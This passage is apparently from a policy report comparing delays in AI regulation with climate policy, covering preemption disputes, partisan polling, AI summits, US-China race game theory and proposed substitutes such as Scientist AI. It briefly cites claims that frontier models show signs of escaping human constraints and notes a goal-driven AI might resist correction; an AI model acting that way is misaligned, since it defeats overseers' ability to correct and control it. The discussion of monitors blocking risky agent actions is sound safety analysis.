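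States may weaken their AI laws before a court rules on them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, Broadband Breakfast reports. But Polis, a Democrat, had disliked the original law since he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits may only have given him an opportunity to change it. The act was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its repeal did little to delay policy on catastrophic risk.

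Pressure on Republican states is closer to partisan capture. The administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their state's AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights" failed, though Trump's opposition may not have decided the outcome, because DeSantis had also been feuding with the leaders of the state House. Even so, a Republican legislator who supports an AI rule now has to defy a Republican president, which was not true in 2024.

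| | For preemption | Against it, or only on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Trump, Cruz and House majority leader Steve Scalise: one light national standard, so that American companies can grow and compete | Blackburn: federal protections must come first. DeSantis and Sanders: states should be free to protect their residents |
| Democrats | Polis in 2025: a pause would give Congress time to write national rules | Representative Lori Trahan: only in return for federal duties on developers. Most others: states are the only governments acting |

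### Trading federal rules for preemption

Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 proposals offered something in exchange for overriding state laws. On 4 June, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

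Trahan and Obernolte followed it with the narrower FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws and regulate the businesses that use AI. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed a further change, floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would remain in force.

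A federal floor gives companies much less of what they want than a ceiling does, because the strictest state can still set the rule they have to follow. Suppose a federal law gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. As a floor, it would override California's usual 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within three days. If the law were a ceiling, no state could set a deadline shorter than seven days.

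The closest climate counterpart is the dispute over state limits on car exhaust. Federal law stops states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but California may do so if the Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver, and other states may copy its rules. Whether states could regulate came to depend on which party controlled the federal government. George W. Bush's administration refused California a waiver for greenhouse gases, Obama's granted it, Trump's withdrew it and Biden's restored it. In 2025 a Republican Congress cancelled the waivers for California's newer rules.

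In 2009 carmakers accepted national limits on greenhouse gases, partly because they feared having to meet California's limits as well. The 2025 moratorium would have taken away a similar reason for AI companies to accept federal rules, since it would have freed them from state rules without requiring anything in return.

Tying federal AI rules to a freeze on state laws has probably slowed the federal rules, because a legislator who wants audits may have to accept the freeze to get them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a safety bill, but Cruz said the committee would not act before the election because the two sides had not agreed (Everett and Gold, 2026,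 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Party conflict does not explain all of the delay. In 2023 and 2024, Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, sought Republican partners for an AI law. But Congress passed no binding rule on advanced AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer's decision to do much of the work in private. Whether or not that was the cause, there was little partisan division over AI at the time.

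### What voters in each party think

Polls about the dangers of AI find almost no difference between the parties. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In an April 2025 academic poll, 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and apprehension about AI was similar in both parties (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found gaps of zero to five points between the parties on safety measures, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*.

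In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents overall said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. This is harder to agree with than the idea that AI should be safe, because it involves a tradeoff. In May 2026, Fox News also found broad agreement that protecting the public should come first.

Questions about the government divide the parties more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, which asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults that February, and Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the answers by party.

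| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, in Tech.co | Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Pew, June 2025, in Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI Policy Institute, in Tech.co | Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
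| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
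| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The 65-point gap was the smallest across the eight issues Annenberg tested, as its researchers stress, but the gap on the economy was only about ten points larger. When a question names Trump, most people answer along party lines, whatever the subject.

The gap between the parties is much wider on climate than on AI when the questions are comparable. In 2020, also under Trump, Pew asked whether the federal government was doing too little about climate change. About nine in ten Democrats said yes and little more than a third of Republicans did, a gap of roughly 50 points. On AI the gap is 24 points, and a majority of Republicans want more regulation.

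The parties were only one point apart in Pew's 2025 survey, but they were moving in opposite directions and had not settled on a shared view. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% to 51%, while the Republican share fell from 59% to 50%. If both trends continued for another two years, the figures would be 56% and 41%, a gap of 15 points, though opinion rarely moves in straight lines.

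In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, under President Trump, Democrats were the more doubtful party. Voters were presumably judging the president more than the technology. The change of president does not so easily explain the shift in confidence in AI companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in these companies, but two years later the parties were 12 points apart. Several technology executives had grown close to Trump in the meantime, which may have made their companies look Republican.

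### Bregman's charge against the left

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman accuses his own side, the left, of denying what is happening with AI, as the right denied what was happening to the climate twenty years ago. His examples include Noam Chomsky, who wrote in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT were incapable of real thought, and the researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots" became a slogan for sceptics.

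Bregman compares how the two groups of deniers retreated. Climate sceptics first said the earth was not warming, then that people were not the cause, then that it would not be so bad, and finally that action would cost too much. AI sceptics first said the models only imitated, then that they could not reason, then that no serious business used them, and finally that the industry was a financial bubble. He notes that, meanwhile, the length of coding task that AI could complete on its own grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026.

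He is right that these critics underestimated the technology. But he doesn't say how many people on the left agree with them, and his best-known examples date from 2023 or earlier. He also stretches the word "denial" when he calls wanting to stop AI development the left's version of climate denial. Someone who wants to halt data centres because they think AI is too dangerous may be mistaken, but they are not denying its power.

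The polls give little support to Bregman's claim as a description of Democratic voters. Their concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, and 87% of them want Congress to address loss of control, which they would be unlikely to want if they thought AI was just a parrot. But none of these polls directly measures whether people think talk of superintelligence is hype, and someone who thinks so can still worry about lost jobs and false information. Bregman's claim was also mainly about journalists, academics and other intellectuals, whom a national survey can't isolate.

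Left-wing writers and politicians also disagree about AI. In an April 2026 editorial, The Nation (2026), a long-running left-wing American magazine, called scepticism about AI "well-founded and necessary". It raised concerns about the wealth and power of technology billionaires, lost jobs, surveillance, and military and police uses, and it attacked Trump's plan for preemption. The editors distrusted the industry, which is different from thinking its products don't work. That September the magazine ran an essay titled "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers". The title implies that some on the left still denied the risks, but the essay's publication shows that a leading left-wing magazine was willing to print the case against them. Senator Bernie Sanders had brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol in April to discuss uncontrolled AI, and Common Dreams praised the event for placing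 the issue inside progressive politics.

Dismissals of AI warnings also come from the right. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* attacks the press for publicising the warnings of a departing Anthropic employee without making clear how briefly he had worked there. This is a reasonable complaint about one source, but it has little bearing on the risk.

Michael Lind (2026) makes a more substantial argument in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, published in the online magazine UnHerd. He thinks AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so existing law in each field, with some changes, can deal with it. This approach works well for a faulty medical device, but it is less clear which regulator would deal with a general-purpose system that escaped its developer's control.

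Lind cites Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, as agreeing with him that existing laws are nearly enough. Trump did write in September that the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" could deal with bad uses of AI. But Khan wrote that governments should pursue new efforts alongside enforcing the laws they have, which gives that view little support. Lind broke publicly with the conservative movement in the 1990s, so he does not simply speak for the right.

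Bregman also leaves out who held power in his comparison. Climate denial delayed policy because a party with enough votes to block bills adopted it. Democrats in Congress did not oppose AI safety rules by arguing that AI was weak, and Democratic legislatures passed the state laws that went furthest. Trump's belief that existing law was enough affected federal policy in 2026 far more than Chomsky's doubts about whether machines can think.

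### What would turn AI into a party issue

People often take their opinions on an unfamiliar policy from politicians they trust. In experiments published by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in 2003, liberal and conservative students supported a generous or a harsh welfare plan depending on which party they believed had endorsed it. Brulle and two colleagues studied American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' statements and votes affected it more than new scientific information did.

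Leaders have begun to give such signals on AI. On 19 November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader, asking for a plan on AI. He suggested a new committee, partly for "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". He had an electoral reason to ask, since more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to an exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. The poll question does not separate worry about electricity bills from worry about extinction.

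Other evidence suggests that the issue is less partisan. Van Hollen replied with a plan for compulsory independent evaluations, but he also promised to advance bipartisan bills and create a bipartisan joint committee (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). An October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Yet few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

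Donors can also push a party towards one position. Oil and gas companies came to give most of their political money to Republicans, who then stood to lose more donations by supporting climate policy. The two main AI donor networks have so far funded candidates in both parties, so neither party has as strong a financial reason to adopt a single position.

People may also come to judge an issue by loyalties they already have. The headline on Lind's essay compares fear of AI to fear of Covid, which divided Americans bitterly by party. International rules carry the same risk. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Pew found in March 2025 that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans. Proposals for domestic safety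 tests already have support in both parties, but a treaty would face a partisan divide from the start, much like the one over the Kyoto Protocol.

Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats in January 2027. Even with 56, they would need at least four Republicans to pass most laws, and Trump could veto them. Those Republicans' voters mostly favour safety rules. But the more successfully Democrats present AI safety as their own cause, the more a Republican who votes for it will appear to be helping the other party.

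## AI summits, rivalry with China and national security

Arguments about competition with China, like the one Ted Cruz made for the 2025 moratorium, usually mix two claims. The first is that officials who treat AI mainly as a contest between states spend less time on its dangers. The second is that if advanced AI makes a state stronger, a government that limits it gives up some of that strength, however seriously it takes the dangers. A new government can stop framing AI as a security issue, but the security value of advanced AI would remain even if every leader believed the warnings.

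### Energy security in 1980

The Iranian revolution disrupted oil supplies in 1979, and the price of oil roughly doubled within a year. Congress responded with the Energy Security Act of 30 June 1980, which created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. Resources' *Whither Synfuels* gives the goals as at least 500,000 barrels a day in 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress put the first stage under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies. It also exempted the loans and purchase agreements from federal environmental review, according to Penn State's summary of the act. That spring the Energy Department and several senators were also pressing electric utilities to burn less oil and gas, mostly by switching to coal. *Legislation* (1980) describes the bills.

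Four scientists, including Roger Revelle and Charles David Keeling, had already told the White House that fuels made from coal release far more carbon dioxide than natural gas does. They wanted the government to start controlling carbon dioxide at once, but officials gave priority to energy security, and Congress ordered a study from the National Academy of Sciences instead. In 1983 the Academy advised that the evidence did not yet justify a move away from fossil fuels.

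The programme did much less harm than its goals implied. Oil prices fell, the major oil companies showed little interest, Congress cut the budget, and the corporation closed in 1986 (Rudolph 2025, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*). Worry about imported oil also led to policies that helped the climate. After the 1973 embargo, Congress made carmakers improve fuel economy and France built dozens of nuclear reactors. Whether the pursuit of energy security raised or lowered emissions depended on what governments used instead of foreign oil.

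### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The U.S. Senate's 95 to 0 vote of 25 July 1997 is the better-known case of rivalry delaying climate policy. The resolution it passed, *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposed any treaty that set new emissions limits for developed countries unless it also set limits for developing ones "within the same compliance period". It listed China first among 129 exempt countries and projected that their combined emissions would overtake those of developed countries as early as 2015. The point was fair, since China's emissions alone overtook those of the United States in about 2006.

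The senators' stated reasons were economic. They listed job losses, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs, and did not mention military power. Robert Byrd, who represented the coal state of West Virginia, opposed the treaty even though he accepted the warning about climate change. In a statement printed in the Congressional Record, he worried about American industry but also complained that the treaty would fail to address "a looming threat to the global environment".

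The Byrd-Hagel resolution was only advisory, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol for approval. Susan Biniaz, a longtime State Department climate lawyer, describes the vote in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* as a signal of dissatisfaction with one-sided limits. Rivalry therefore plausibly helped delay American emission limits, although the senators' fear was economic, that factories would move to China. Perlo (2025) points out in *After Paris* that the quarrel over China's status as a developing country never involved security fears as intense as those about AI.

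### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the summits' declarations is binding.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | What it contains on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Possible "catastrophic" harm, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
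| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs, including China but not the United States or Britain | A general aim that AI should be safe, alongside inclusion, access and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States, China and Britain | "Security aspects" and voluntary measures by industry; no mention of safety or risk |

The word "safety" appears more than ten times in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories also acknowledged problems of control. By contrast, the text adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is mostly about access, skills and economic growth.

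Two governments refused to sign the summit statement in Paris, for different reasons. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to *Read*, The Spectator's transcript of the speech. DW reported that he also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

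A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute continued to study loss of control, so the new name did not mean that British officials had dropped that concern. In June 2025, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

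The American delegation had less to object to in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected central oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of computer chips against Chinese competition. Leading AI companies voluntarily committed to publish data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome omitted it. The Indian government later raised its count of endorsements of the declaration to 91, according to New India Samachar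 (2026).

Security rivalry explains only part of this change. Each host chose the agenda, and France and India both wanted investment. France announced more than €109 billion, and India expected over $200 billion. Many of the countries that joined after Bletchley cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Since the Bletchley declaration was not binding, governments gave up only a shared statement of concern. Still, they were moving in the opposite direction from the climate negotiators of the 1990s. At the first UN climate conference, in 1995, governments declared their existing promises inadequate and agreed to negotiate stronger ones, which led to the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

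### The American position and military use

The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The goal was not new or confined to one party. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. Altman and Amodei have both said that democracies need to build it before authoritarian states do (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Both men also signed the extinction statement, so the security value of AGI seems to matter even to people who take the danger seriously.

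In other cases the rivalry looks more like a convenient argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed limits on training with copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. The limits might well slow American companies down, but so would nearly any rule that costs them money. The same argument could therefore be made against nearly any such rule, whether or not the rule is a good one.

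The military value of the models became much more concrete over the same period. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

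That dispute shows how much a company can lose through restraint when the state wants its product. But it was about how the military may use a model, and a government could insist on unrestricted use of the models it buys while also requiring developers to test them.

The summits mostly avoided military AI. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note that, like its predecessors, it covers only civil uses. A separate statement in Paris called for limits on autonomous weapons, but only 26 of 60 countries agreed to it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. In the climate negotiations at Kyoto, the United States also won an exemption for emissions from multilateral military operations. Negotiators could leave those out and still cover nearly all emissions, but an AI agreement that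 leaves out military systems might miss some of the most dangerous ones.

### When mutual restraint is stable

The case for racing is that a state should build advanced AI quickly whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument as a table of payoffs and then revise the numbers. Both versions appear below, with a third that fits the situation as Katzke and Futerman (2024) see it in *The Manhattan Trap*. Each number is the payoff to one state, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

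| This state | Its rival | Case for racing | Revised version | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for racing to build advanced AI rests on a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each state would gain by breaking it.

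In the revised version, a lone racer gets 3, because a lead in AI may not bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival with slightly weaker AI might still be able to defend itself. It might also steal the leading model, and companies could not yet stop a determined state from doing so. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers racing is never worse than holding back, and is better if the rival races, so a state with even slight doubts about its rival should still race. For holding back to be the better choice, a lone racer would have to do worse than a state that holds back along with its rival.

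In the trust dilemma, a state that races alone gets only 2 because racing endangers the state itself, while mutual restraint gives each state 3. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is a mutual race. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one half.

Which set of numbers is right depends mostly on how bad and how likely a catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race to superintelligence in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version with two equally advanced states, let winning safely be worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If only one races, and is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe,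 it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C is more than about 2.3. A state that considers a catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good should therefore hold back if its rival does.

If the rival is racing anyway, whether holding back is better depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If the total risk stays at 15%, holding back gives up the chance of winning without reducing the risk. If a second racer doubles the risk to 30%, holding back is better, again once C is more than about 2.3.

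The 15% risk estimate comes from surveys of AI researchers, and the result depends heavily on it. A leader who puts the risk at 1% should race alone unless C is more than 49. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think the room is growing as leaders come to fear catastrophe more. They also find an awkward case in which the leading state is frightened enough to pause but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake.

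Even when both states want restraint, each has to detect cheating by the other quickly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a mutual race is always a stable outcome, and that joint pacing can be stable too, depending on the risk. At low risk, joint pacing is unstable however quickly cheating is detected. At moderate risk it is stable only if detection is fast enough, and at high enough risk it is stable however long detection takes. But faster detection can also make things worse at first, according to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that are unsure whether their rivals are rational. This happens at middling levels of trust, where each firm becomes tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

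Inspection also creates a security risk. A War on the Rocks article on a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs argues that better tools for catching cheats would also let inspectors infer more of the other side's secrets. By contrast, a government can estimate another country's carbon emissions from its fuel use without learning much of military value.

States can also change the payoffs of the AI race. A state that expects to lose might sabotage or attack its rival's data centres. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. If rivals believed this, they would be less afraid of losing and have less reason to race. But such promises are hard to believe from a government that talks about winning.

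### Why good evidence may not move a rival

In these models a state holds back only if it believes the danger is large. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, explains why even a strong warning might not end the race. Two AI laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that persuades its rival to slow down also improves its own position, so the rival has reason to suspect that the warning is a tactic.

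Suspicion can make a warning much less persuasive. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that a laboratory would send a warning 90% of the time if it were. If the rival believes the laboratory would also send a warning 10% of the time when the danger wasn't real, hearing one should raise the rival's estimate to 50%. If the rival suspects that the false warning rate is 80%, and can't judge the evidence for itself, the estimate should rise only to about 11%, even if the evidence is excellent.

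In the model, laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they would act, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. A laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence also undermines trust in whatever it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check them.

The model is about companies, but governments have reacted to climate warnings in the same way. In 2012 Donald Trump wrote that the Chinese had invented global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. Some officials in poorer countries have long suspected that rich countries use climate concerns to hold back their development. Those governments could check the climate warnings themselves, but neither China nor the United States can check the other's warnings about unreleased models.

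*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a real disaster, if limited, would change little unless it changed what the racers stood to gain or lose. It could speed up the race if each side trusted its own system more than its rival's. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives some reason to doubt this. It frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. However, both sides had seen the same danger, and neither suspected the other of inventing it.

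### What China has said and done

The case for racing also assumes that China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted this in 2025, citing research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for it in Chinese rhetoric or in public evidence on investment. There is some evidence the other way. Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used the plan to argue that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", but a company's plan is not necessarily its government's.

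China also regulates AI already. Since August 2023 it has had binding rules for public generative AI services, which must pass security assessments if they could influence public opinion. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the 2023 rules are largely about political content. Until the new standards appear, nobody can tell how far they will deal with catastrophic risk.

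An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, was more direct. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay does not set policy, and the early-warning model suggests that American officials might read it as an attempt to persuade the leading country to slow down. But Qiushi is an unlikely place for a message to Washington, because it is written mainly for party officials.

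*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, says the climate movement was "mostly" wrong about China. China refused binding targets for years and helped cause the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The campaigner suspects that talk of an AI arms race suits American laboratories that would rather avoid strict rules at home.

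This is a good reason not to assume that China will always refuse, but it doesn't show that China would accept limits on AI. China built its solar industry because it made the country richer and less dependent on imported fuel. It remains by far the largest emitter, as the campaigner acknowledges. Its record suggests that it acts on a global risk when that also serves its own interests. The Qiushi essay matters because it treats loss of control as a danger to everyone, including China.

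### When security fears speed up action

National security concerns have also led to some of the fastest action on AI. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, the law under which Congress had first funded synthetic fuel, to make developers report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. His order presented advanced models as a security problem because they might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so he could act without waiting for Congress. The order did not limit what companies could build, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

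Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, later complained that officials had imposed regulation under the guise of national security. Cruz and his allies cite national security to oppose regulation, so both sides use the argument. Even the plan to win the race called for government tests of advanced models for security risks, and for screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it restricted Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026.

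Climate policy got a similar boost in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union raised its 2030 renewable energy target from a planned 40% to 42.5% because it wanted to stop buying Russian gas. Security concerns helped climate policy in this case because wind and solar power replaced the fuel that made Europe vulnerable.

Security framing therefore delayed only some AI policies. It gave opponents of broad rules a ready argument and probably made the American government less willing to discuss international limits, but it also brought forward reporting and testing for hacking and biological weapons. It does less to advance policy on loss of control, because security agencies are used to looking for an enemy who intends harm. They may also want some of the dangerous abilities for themselves, such as breaking into foreign computers.

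## Proposals to pause or pace AI and the missing substitute

The European Union was able to raise its renewable energy target after Russia invaded Ukraine partly because wind and solar power had become cheap. Twenty years earlier, the same target would have meant much higher electricity bills. The missing-substitute explanation is that governments were slow to limit emissions because fossil fuels had no affordable replacement, and moved faster once one appeared. If advanced AI has no replacement, a government that restrains it must ask people to give up some of its benefits. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed restraints ranging from a 14-day wait to an open-ended ban, and two companies have held back models they had already built.

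### How solar panels and batteries became cheap

Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Battery prices fell by about as much. In BloombergNEF's annual survey, a lithium-ion pack cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $115 in 2024. At those prices, the 60 kilowatt-hour battery of a mid-sized electric car would have cost over $60,000 in 2010 and about $6,900 in 2024. Most of that fall had already happened when California and the European Union adopted rules to end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035.

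One objection is that policy itself made the substitutes cheap. The price of solar panels has tended to fall by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. Ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, but somebody has to buy the early panels while they are still expensive. Germany did so from 2000, when a new law guaranteed producers of solar power a high price for 20 years, and China later supported panel factories. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012.

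If they are right, the lack of a substitute helped cause the delay in climate policy and partly resulted from it. If governments had bought solar panels on a large scale in the 1980s, solar power might have become cheap years sooner. A government could make the same mistake if it waits for safer AI to become competitive before restricting the riskier kind.

### Four possible substitutes for advanced AI

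There are four main candidates for a substitute for advanced AI, and each gives something up:

| Candidate | Benefit lost | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems built for one task | Help with varied or unexpected work | Programmers, office workers and the companies that sell general models |
| "Scientist AI", which answers questions but does not act | Work that AI completes by itself | Businesses that use AI agents, and the agents' developers |
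| The same systems with more safety work | Some speed, and some legitimate requests | Developers, and users whose work resembles misuse |
| Slower development | Benefits arrive later | People who cannot wait, such as the seriously ill |

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how good a narrow system can be. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold also can't hack a computer or deceive anyone. But most people want AI to do more than one thing, and general models are moving into specialist work. OpenAI believes its general model GPT-6.2 Astra is the best in the world for scientists, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Some narrow systems would also be very dangerous, such as one that only designed viruses.

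Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025. One part of the system would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would have no goals of its own, which Bengio hopes would remove the main reason an AI might resist correction. It could also act as a check on a riskier AI agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking any above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low, because even at one in a million, agents taking a million actions a day, each just under the limit, would cause about one serious harm a day.

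A user could also turn a question-answering system into a crude agent by asking it what to do next, doing that, and asking again. Scientist AI has had little funding. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, started in June 2025 with about $30 million. Bregman puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $45 billion by May 2026, a rate at which the company would take in $30 million in about six hours.

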